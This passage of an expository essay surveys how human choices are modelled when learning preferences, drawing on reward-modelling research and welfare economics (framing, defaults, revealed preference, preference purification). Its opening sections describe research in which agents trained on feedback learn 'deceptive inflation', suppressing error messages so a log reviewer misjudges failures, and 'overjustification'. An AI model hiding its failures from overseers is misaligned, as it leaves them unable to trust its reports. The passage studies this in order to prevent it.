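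Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when a developer trains a system on such feedback. In their model, the annotator sees some evidence about each course of events, forms a belief about what really happened, and follows the Boltzmann rule using the expected return under that belief. The noise is exactly what the analyst assumes. But an analyst who takes the answers at face value learns how good each course of events looks, and a system trained on the result will try to look good. (This is different from hidden context, where the learning algorithm lacks information about the annotators. Here the annotators lack information about the events.)

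In one of their examples, a software agent tries to install a program while the annotator reads only the log. The agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the program, the annotator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose that half of all attempts fail and that skipping the installation is worth 0, a success 6, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −4. When the log doesn't mention the program, the annotator thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

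| | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left visible | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Errors hidden, as the annotator sees it | 6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Training on this annotator's comparisons teaches the agent to hide its errors, which leaves the annotator worse off. This would not happen if the annotator suspected a hidden failure more than half the time.

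Annotators can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the annotator tends to assume that a silent agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that prove it did the work, even though the annotator would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they call hiding errors "deceptive inflation". They proved that if events fully determine the evidence the annotator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of the two, compared with an optimal policy that looks worse.

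Modeling the annotator's beliefs is not always enough to identify their values. If the analyst knows what the annotator would believe after seeing any evidence, the analyst can infer the expected return under each of those beliefs from unlimited comparisons, up to a constant. Different sets of returns fit the comparisons equally well if they have the same average under every belief. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If the annotator considers both equally likely, a value of 6 for both kinds of success fits the answers, and so does a value of 2 for an open success and 10 for one with hidden errors. With the second pair, hiding errors has an average value of 3 and leaving them visible has an average of 0, so even an analyst with a perfect model of the annotator's beliefs could end up training the agent to hide its errors.

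This ambiguity depends on the task, and the example with long logs has none. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated annotator, using two sets of beliefs for each. Ordinary training never found the optimal behaviour. Training that took the annotator's beliefs into account found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the comparisons had not ruled out worse behaviour, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

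People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a computer did, so Lang and Forré model them as thinking in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The annotator's score for a video is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the annotator believes the feature is present. If the robot's hand is in front of the ball and the annotator believes it is holding the ball, the analyst can attribute the high score to grasping rather than to the hand being in front of the camera.

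The analyst can work out the value of everything that might happen if the annotators' beliefs vary enough. Suppose annotators always believe that a hand is either near a ball and holding it, or neither. The analyst can then learn only the combined value of being near and holding from their scores. Adding a side-view video that shows the hand near the ball but empty lets the analyst separate the two values. The main theory assumes that annotators report scores directly, which avoids the complications of comparisons.

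Lang and Forré also show that the analyst's model of beliefs can be inexact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. These requirements conflict, since a more flexible model usually leaves more possibilities open. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't yet tested the idea.

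### Options that change how people see each other

The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger menus give each option a fixed utility, regardless of the other options available. But people's choices often depend on those other options. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. When people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, 70% pick Paris. Adding a trip to London without coffee raises the share who pick London with coffee from 30% to 40%. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding an option can only lower the shares of the existing ones.

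Psychologists have sometimes taken such *context effects* as evidence that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues build on a theory in which preferences are stable but people can't perceive their own utilities exactly. Someone considering a set of options gets a noisy impression of how much they like each one. They also judge, with occasional mistakes, which option is better on each attribute, such as price or comfort. They combine the two kinds of evidence and choose the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee gains from the comparison because it clearly beats another option. The same mechanism could explain Savage's example of the child, the two bicycles and the pony.

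Calculating the model's predictions exactly takes too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They also made a combined version in which the weight a person gives each attribute can shift with the average attributes of the options. They compared five models on existing data from people choosing the best of three hotels, the more compact of two voting districts, the best of six cars, or the best-value of three properties. One of the five, from earlier research, assumes that people consider only the attributes that vary most among the options. Lower numbers in the table mean better predictions.

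| Data | Bradley–Terry | Most varied attributes only | Shifting weights only | Noisy perception only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The voting-district data matter most here because they are the only pairwise comparisons. The combined model reduced prediction error on them by about 4.5%, so context can affect answers even when there are only two options. The hotel and property studies used menus designed to produce context effects, so their results probably exaggerate how much accuracy the Bradley–Terry model loses in ordinary use. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the inferred utilities are closer to the truth, as the example of the van in the corridor showed.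 De Peuter and colleagues tested the benefits for tasks such as designing drainage networks, but with simulated people.

### Shortcuts in kidney allocation

People also simplify hard comparisons by ignoring some of the information. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people said they cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient and chose the one with the higher count.

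*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) presents a model that can represent such shortcuts. In the first stage, the person converts each feature into a score, for instance by giving every number of dependents above zero the same score. The conversion for one feature can depend on the value of another. In the second stage, the person combines the scores with a rule such as the Bradley–Terry formula. This structure follows from a few assumptions, including that the order of the patients doesn't matter and that the choice rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C.

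They applied the model to two earlier studies, one with 15 participants and one with 40, in which people chose between pairs of patients. The patients in the smaller study differed in their dependents, expected years of life gained, alcohol consumption and criminal record. Those in the larger study differed in their elderly dependents, years of life gained, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also created five simulated decision-makers whose shortcuts they knew. The table shows the share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

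| Method | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression on the features | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight. But the two methods can describe the same person quite differently. In the two-stage model of one participant, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression showed neither pattern, but it predicted 76% of this person's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

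The evidence that the two-stage model finds people's real shortcuts comes mostly from simulations. One simulated decision-maker gave a point for more years of life gained, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, then added random noise. The model recovered both thresholds. No equivalent check was possible for the human participants, and Cousins and colleagues say their explanations still need testing with users.

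Comparisons can show that a person uses a shortcut without showing whether it reflects their values. Someone who ignores the number of dependents may believe that a parent of three deserves no priority over a parent of one, or may just be saving effort. Cousins and colleagues suggest correcting shortcuts that result from fatigue or bias, using a rule that the person chooses. This correction requires a normative assumption about which shortcuts are errors, and the comparisons don't provide one.

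### How much a wrong model matters

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred values. Most research on this concerns demonstrations. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the model by how far its predicted action probabilities differ from the person's real ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

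Their first result is discouraging. They proved that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value. The construction is contrived, though, because this person deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

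They also proved a reassuring limit on the error in the reward. It applies, roughly, when an action that has become less likely as some part of the reward increases doesn't become more likely again as that part increases further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model, where c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. If c is 0.5 and the average difference is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04.

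Hong and colleagues showed that, for a short-sighted person, the difference in behaviour is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount rate. This bound can be too loose to be useful. With four possible actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount rates of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in reality, it permits a difference of 40.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and also collected demonstrations from 10 real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a system to imitate them, then gradually moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank without sudden jumps. But the algorithm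 had to infer only this position, and the behaviour treated as real was a single imitation of all ten players combined.

Larger errors in the model can seriously harm reward inference. *Human irrationality* reports that, in simulated demonstrations by irrational people, inference was much worse when the analyst wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when the analyst knew about the irrationality. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so they went to a nearby reward instead of a distant one they couldn't see. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

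Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more mixed conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also concerns demonstrations. An analyst can be badly wrong about the noise and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the actions a person takes most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones. But any error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies, because demonstrations leave potential shaping undetermined and shaping cancels out only at the discount rate used to define it. A large enough potential magnifies even a tiny discrepancy. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine a single reward.

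Lang and colleagues proved a bound for comparisons when the analyst's model of the annotator's beliefs is slightly wrong. If the true beliefs leave no ambiguity, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in that model. The bound doesn't cover errors about what the annotator is comparing. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the answers, and those scores can be far from the annotator's values.

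The analyst also cannot use a bound like Hong and colleagues' to check for such an error, because the bound depends on how well the model would predict behaviour given the true reward. For the van in the corridor, the partial return model with the true reward predicts a 50–50 split, but annotators choose the rightward clip 98% of the time. The analyst never sees this discrepancy, because they don't know the true reward and the model fits perfectly with the wrong one.

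## How welfare economics treats choices that may be mistakes

Economists faced the problem of mistaken choices long before reward models existed. For example, an employer deciding whether to enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically may want to do what the staff would prefer. The main evidence is what people choose, but many keep whichever option is the default, so their choices may not reflect their preferences. Welfare economics, the study of which policies make people better off, has developed several ways to use such choices.

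### Reading preferences directly off choices

The classical method assumes that every choice shows what the person prefers. In Samuelson's setting, a shopper with $10 buys basket X for $10 when basket Y costs $9. The shopper could have bought Y, so the economist concludes that the shopper prefers X. Under Samuelson's consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, the shopper must then never buy Y when X would cost the same or less. For choices from a menu, the axiom means that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available.

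As with Luce's axiom, a person cannot violate this axiom in pairwise comparisons if they answer each question only once. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A therefore satisfies it. If they then chose from all three options, they would violate the axiom, because they rejected each option in one of the pairs. If there are no cycles, one answer for every pair gives a complete ranking. That ranking predicts what the person will choose from any larger menu, as long as they also obey the axiom there.

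The theory has no error term, so an annotator who picks A over B 73% of the time and B the rest of the time either violates the axiom or is indifferent between the two.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two reasons for judging people's welfare by a ranking derived from their choices. The first is that people have objectives and their choices reveal them. In planner-and-reward terms, this assumes a perfectly rational planner. The second is that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever lies behind them. "Prefers x to y" then means only that the person picks x from the pair, and there is no hidden reward to infer. The two justifications give the same answers only when choices are consistent.

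### Sen's objection

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen objected that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. Suppose a guest is offered the last apple in a bowl and politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if the bowl had held two. These choices break the weak axiom, because the guest chooses taking nothing over taking an apple in the first case and reverses that choice in the second. The guest has made no mistake, though, because they want an apple but don't want to take the last one.

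An economist could restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the description of each option includes every feature of the decision, each option is available in only one decision. No two choices can then conflict, and no choice is a guide to any other. Someone has to decide which features matter to the chooser, because this can't be determined from the choices alone.

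Pairwise data can hide the guest's motive. Suppose the guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice on offer, so given any two slices, they take the smaller one. Their choices are consistent, so an analyst would conclude that they like small slices best. The analyst would discover the problem only by offering three slices at once and seeing the guest take the middle one.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) credit Sen with showing that rational people can break the usual axioms, and they prove a related theorem in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. Let h(x|X) be how happy a person is when they choose x from the menu X. Assume that the person is fully rational and always picks the option with the highest h on the menu. Then for any pattern of choices and any menu Z, there is a function h that explains all the choices and makes Z the menu that leaves the person happiest. This is because adding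 the same large number to the happiness of every option on Z makes Z as good as one likes without changing what the person picks from any menu.

Their most realistic example concerns envy. In experiments, most people would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. They may be pleased for the stranger, or they may resent coming out behind but feel even worse about taking money from someone to avoid it. In the second case, they would be happier if somebody else imposed the equal split. Asking them which menu they would like to face doesn't distinguish the two cases, because choosing a menu that contains only the equal split also deprives the stranger of money.

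In the theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, every reward is compatible with the behaviour because the planner is unknown. Here the planner is known and perfect, and the problem arises because the reward can depend on the menu. Economists usually assume that it doesn't, so that h(x|X) is the same for every menu containing x. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often reasonable, but people's choices can't confirm it. Reward modelling makes the same assumption when it gives a response the same utility whichever response it was paired with.

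### Ranking only what people never reverse

The features that change a choice often seem unrelated to anyone's motives. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but as Infante and colleagues note, that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

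Selling and choosing are two *frames*, features of how a choice is presented that may alter the choice without altering what is at stake. (Bernheim and Rangel call them "ancillary conditions".) Their proposal is to rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. Here is what that implies for a single student who would behave like the median seller when selling and like the median chooser when choosing:

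| Alternative to the mug | When selling | When choosing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Keeps the mug | Takes the mug | Mug above $2 |
| $5 | Keeps the mug | Takes the money | None |
| $9 | Sells the mug | Takes the money | $9 above the mug |

If the student's choices within each frame maximise some utility function, and every menu could appear in every frame, then the rule ranks x above y exactly when every frame's utility function puts x higher. The more similar the rankings are across frames, the fewer pairs the rule leaves unranked.

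One attraction of the rule is that its rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person offered all three could then pick none of them, because they never pick an option when one ranked above it is available. But they have to pick something, so the cycle is impossible.

This argument needs choices from larger menus, which pairwise datasets lack. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A from all three. With the pairs alone, the rule ranks the options in a cycle, so each has another above it. The three-way choice breaks the cycle because the person has now chosen A when C was available and C when A was available, which leaves A and C unranked. A still ranks above B, and B above C, so only A has nothing above it.

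Bernheim and Rangel also proved that the rule never ranks anything on a menu above what the person picked from it. Any other rule with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked. But the rule gives no ranking exactly where advice would be most useful. If someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty, the rule ranks neither taking strawberry nor taking nothing above the other.

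An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model with finite β sometimes picks the worse option. With unlimited data, each option in every pair is therefore chosen at least once, and the rule ranks none of the pairs. The rule is useful when choices change with something the analyst can see, such as the wording of a question, but of little use when they change at random.

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude suspect situations before applying the rule, so that it can rank more options. The exclusions can decide the result. Excluding the selling frame makes $5 better than the mug, and excluding the choosing frame reverses the ranking. The same is true for the person who plans to wait a day for $110 but takes $100 when the moment comes. Some economists would discard the second choice because they think temptation distorted it. Others would discard the plan because they think people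 appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the pattern of choices can't settle which one to exclude, and ask economists to state and defend their exclusions. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* compares a general policy of trusting only choices that stay the same across contexts with one of trusting only choices that people make after deliberating, but neither policy follows from the choices themselves.

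### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin take nearly the opposite approach. They want to use an explicit theory of the mistake to work out what the person was trying to achieve, and are willing to conclude that someone prefers an option they didn't choose. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe three steps. First, the analyst finds a setting where the person's preferences are obvious, so that their choices reveal their beliefs. The analyst then compares those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, the analyst writes down a theory of the mistake that also applies elsewhere, and uses it to interpret choices where the preferences are less obvious.

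Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate this with a fair coin. A woman who has just seen three heads in a row chooses between two bets on the next flip:

| Bet | If heads | If tails | Average for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120 | $90 | $105 |
| Second | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |

She takes the second. If she cares only about the average payment, she must believe the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and if she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the higher average payment. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

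Now she bets on fruit, and after three heads she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An analyst who assumed she had the odds right would find this puzzling, because the rejected bet offers more of both fruits at the same chances. Once the analyst knows about the fallacy, the choice makes sense, because she thinks tails is more likely and wants the oranges to come with tails. If she puts the chance of tails at 60% and values each additional apple or orange as much as the last one of its kind, an orange must be worth at least three and a half apples to her. In Kőszegi and Rabin's phrase, her preferences are "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior".

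Under the theory, she can also be better off with options she wouldn't choose. Suppose she could bet on a new coin instead, but the first bet would pay only $120 or $89 and the second only $84 or $120. She has seen no flips of this coin, so she would take the first bet, which pays $104.50 on average, $2 more than she gets from the old coin. But if she could pick the coin, she might well pick the old one, because its prizes are larger and she thinks she can predict it.

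The method extends to beliefs about oneself. An experimenter can ask people to bet a small sum on whether they will choose a starter or a main course later. Suppose they bet on the main course when they are hungry and on the starter when they are full, but what they order depends only on how hungry they are when they order. Then some of their bets are wrong, and the analyst can see in which direction. Kőszegi and Rabin connect this with a study of long-term heroin addicts, who valued a future dose of a heroin substitute less when they weren't craving it.

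The argument depends on its first step, in which the analyst assumes that the woman's liking for money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. Her choices can't confirm this, because we could predict her coin bets just as well by supposing that she is rational and enjoys betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation because it is bizarre and doesn't explain the fruit, whereas the fallacy explains both the bets and the fruit. This is a good reason, but it draws on what we already believe about people. It also works best when there is a fact to be wrong about, such as whether a coin is fair, and no comparable fact determines the right price of a mug.

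Economists disagree about whether to build such theories at all. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti defend welfare economics based on models of how people choose against the "model-less" approach, of which Bernheim and Rangel's rule is the standard example. The jam example shows what a model can add. If the shopper walks away from thirty flavours because comparing them is exhausting, the choice from the small menu is the better guide and strawberry is best. But the same two choices also fit a model in which the shopper buys jam from the small display only because refusing feels awkward, and in that case walking away is best.

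Many applied economists have taken the model-based approach anyway. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of work that still assumes that people pursue their own welfare, but imperfectly.

### What a default can reveal

Both approaches become harder to use when the analyst sees each person choose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method that handles that case without a full theory of the mistake. Suppose people choose between A and B, and one is the default, which they get if they do nothing. When A is the default, 70% end up with A, but only 40% do when B is the default.

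Goldin and Reck make four assumptions. First, the default doesn't change which option anyone prefers. Second, the people who face one default are similar to those who face the other, as they would be if defaults were assigned at random. Third, anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option. Fourth, no one would choose B when A is the default and A when B is the default.

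The last assumption lets the analyst work out the size of each group without knowing which people belong to it. The 40% who choose A when B is the default would also choose A if A were the default. The 30% who choose B when A is the default would also choose B if B were the default. The remaining 30% choose whatever the default is.

| Group | Share | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 40% | A |
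| Always choose B | 30% | B |
| Follow the default | 30% | Unknown |

The share of the population that prefers A is between 40%, if everyone who follows the default prefers B, and 70%, if they all prefer A. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. Among the people who choose consistently, 40 in every 70 prefer A, or 57%. That is also the share in the whole population if following the default is unrelated to preference.

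There are good reasons to doubt that it is unrelated. People may bother to reject a default only when they care enough about the difference. If those who prefer A tend to care a lot and those who prefer B only a little, more of the people who prefer B will stay with whichever default they are given, and 57% will be too high.

Goldin and Reck suggest testing this by changing how susceptible people are to the default without changing what they want, for example by giving them more time. Suppose that with more time, 60% choose A when it is the default and 45% when it isn't. Then 45% always choose A, 40% always choose B, and 15% follow the default. An additional 5% of the population now always chooses A, and an additional 10% always chooses B. So among the people who followed the default only when rushed, one in three prefers A. If the remaining followers are like them, 50% of the whole population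 prefers A, not 57%.

The range of 40% to 70% also assumes that nobody chooses against the default. If 30% of people always chose the non-default option, they would account for all of the 30% who choose B when A is the default, and for 30 of the 40 percentage points who choose A when B is the default. Only 10% of the population would then choose A under both defaults, nobody would choose B under both, and 60% would follow the default. The observed percentages would be the same, but the share preferring A could be anything from 10% to 100%.

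Someone fitting a reward model would interpret the same figures in yet another way. Suppose the frame is the order of two responses on the screen, and annotators choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. A Bradley–Terry model with an added term for position, like the one Wang and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, would attribute the average of the two log-odds, about 0.2, to the responses themselves. It gives everyone the same utilities, so it implies every annotator slightly prefers A. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, between 30% and 60% of them prefer B. With only one answer from each annotator, we can't tell which description is right.

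### Who wants a pension

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined. Afterwards, 85.9% did. By the same arithmetic as before, 63.2% of employees were unaffected by the default, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. What this implies about everyone depends on what the analyst is prepared to add:

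| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35% to 100% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen to join as the others | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and following the default is unrelated to preference | 78% |
| All four, and it is unrelated among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and people reject a default only when enough is at stake | 69% |

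The data give some evidence against the fourth row. In groups where more employees ignored the default, a larger share of those who ignored it wanted to join. The 75% estimate allows for such differences between groups, but not within them. The last row comes from a model that assumes the value of joining is normally distributed within each group and the effort of opting out is the same for everyone in the group. Unlike 49.1% and 85.9%, none of the three single figures is a direct measurement.

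All six rows also depend on the assumption that employees who would make the same choice under either default are choosing well. Some people may never join under either default because they always put off saving. Goldin and Reck's method corrects only mistakes that change with the frame, so, as they acknowledge, it would record these people as preferring not to join, just as traditional revealed preference would.

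### What each method assumes about the planner

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each of these methods makes the inference possible by restricting the planner. The classical method allows only the perfect planner. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude a situation, which amounts to assuming that the planner fails there and can be trusted elsewhere. This assumption is normative, because the person behaves just as deliberately, or as carelessly, in one situation as in the other. An analyst who excludes nothing avoids this assumption but learns less. Even then, treating the resulting ranking as a guide to welfare assumes that what people choose in every frame is good for them.

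Kőszegi and Rabin assume much more. They specify the planner in detail, at least for beliefs, and apply it to choices of fruit as well as bets on coins. This lets them infer a preference that the person acts against. They assume that the coin is fair, which anyone can test, and they judge that nobody really values betting on tails after a run of heads.

Goldin and Reck also make both normative and empirical assumptions. Their assumption that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer is normative. Their assumption that nobody chooses an option only when it is not the default is empirical. Researchers could test it by observing the same people under both defaults, though the first choice might influence the second. The assumption that people's preferences are statistically independent of whether they follow the default is harder to classify, because it depends partly on what default-followers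 prefer, and their choices under the two defaults don't reveal that. Giving these people more time can help reveal the preferences only of those who then stop following the default, and only if the analyst trusts their new choices.

These methods differ in how they treat an annotator who consistently chooses the response they like less. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank the less-liked response higher, and Goldin and Reck's method would count the annotator among those who prefer it. Kőszegi and Rabin's method could detect the reversal if the annotator also chose $5 over $10, because it assumes that people want more money. The analyst would still have to assume that someone who reverses their choices about money also reverses their choices between responses.

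### Choices and written instructions

People can also say what they want, which might make it unnecessary to infer this from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two sources of information. In the experiment, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, was given only a person's 13 choices, and another was given only the instructions. Each person then chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent predicted the choice.

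| Information given to the agent | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

Two past choices from the more difficult questions were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, while two from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%. The success of the AI-written instructions suggests that the information can be put into words but that people have trouble doing so. People also judged poorly which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people had picked the better one to act for them, which is not clearly better than guessing.

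Choices had a real but small advantage over instructions, and it varied a good deal between people. Choices did better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%. A traditional statistical model predicted 75% of the choices, doing as well as the AI agents. It assumed that people maximise expected utility with logistic errors, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to lotteries.

Ellis and Huang say their result shows that people communicate their preferences better through choices. That is fair if the later choices express what people want. But the agents were scored on how well they predicted those choices, so an agent that learned to repeat someone's mistakes scored better than one that avoided them. An agent trained on the coin bettor's past choices would score well if it kept taking the bet that pays $102.50.

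Some of the lottery questions were designed to raise this kind of doubt. They tested whether people who prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger. The second question divides both probabilities by four, which under expected utility theory should not change the answer. Many people switch. The theory implies that at least one of their two choices is a mistake, but not which one, as Infante and colleagues point out about a similar puzzle. The more of these switches people made, the greater the advantage of choices over instructions. Their preferences may have been too complicated to put into words, as Ellis and Huang suggest, or their instructions may have described what they wanted while their choices fell short of it.

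An agent that has both the choices and the instructions must decide which to follow when they conflict. When the two led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The experiment can't show which model served people better in those cases, because its only record of what they wanted is their later choices.

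## Whether there is a true preference behind a mistaken choice

Calling an answer a mistake implies that another answer would have been right. Similarly, economists who ask whether data identify a person's utilities assume that the person has utilities. That assumption may be false. In the coffee mug experiment, sellers and choosers valued the mugs very differently, and there may be no true value that either group got wrong.

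Much of behavioural economics assumes that people have a true preference behind a mistaken choice. Infante and colleagues criticise this assumption, which they call *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. When someone's choices break the usual rules of consistency, economists who make this assumption treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. For Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", choosing without error means choosing with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

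### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that this project relies on a strange picture of a human being, in which a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell. Inattention, temptation and muddle make up the shell and distort what the agent wants to do. Purifying preferences means working out what the agent wants despite these distortions. But psychologists have found no such agent, and economists who use the picture explain only the departures from rational choice, not where the rational choices are supposed to come from. A literal reading of the Bradley–Terry model gives a similar picture, with the utilities inside and β describing the interference.

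Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether the display would still affect him. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent one, and it is hard to say what principle of reasoning he would break. Even if rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

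The argument shows only that removing errors of reasoning *need not* leave a single preference. Infante and colleagues accept that in some cases it clearly does. Households often fail to choose the cheapest of several suppliers selling identical electricity, and nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. Unlike cake and fruit, these options have an objective ranking, by price.

In a harder case, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments violate expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed fitting a model with distorted probability weights to the answers, then replacing those weights with the true probabilities to choose the treatment. Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error was. Someone who has just read that a risk is 1% will say, if asked, that it is 1%. The patient chose *as if*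 the probabilities were different, but this only means that the model fits the answers, not that the patient believed anything false.

They don't object if the doctor describes the procedure more modestly, as "regularising" the answers so that a tractable model can use them. An economist mapping unemployment has to assign everyone one home address, including people who have two or none, but doesn't conclude that these people have a true address they don't know about.

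### Hausman's reply and the coherent self

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but goes on one anyway and immediately regrets it. He argues that she would surely prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, and that we can tell this from her other attitudes without supposing that an inner rational agent has already chosen the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, replied that Hausman was still implicitly relying on an inner agent.

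Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to resolve the dispute by separating two senses of "rational". In the procedural sense, a preference is rational if the right kind of reasoning produced it, so purified preferences seem to need a reasoner. In the structural sense, a person is rational if their attitudes fit together, however those attitudes arose. If you intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires choosing fruit, and believe that the choice is up to you, then structural rationality requires you to intend to choose fruit. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of the person who meets all such requirements and whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to the real ones.

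This removes the inner agent but creates two problems, both of which Beck discusses. The first is explaining why the preferences of a more coherent, hypothetical person should matter to the real one. Beck answers that preferences are only evidence of what makes a life go well, and that a coherent set is better evidence than an incoherent one. If fruit would be good for the coherent woman, it is probably good for the actual woman too. I find this plausible when the two differ in some minor confusion, but less so when the difference affects what each would enjoy.

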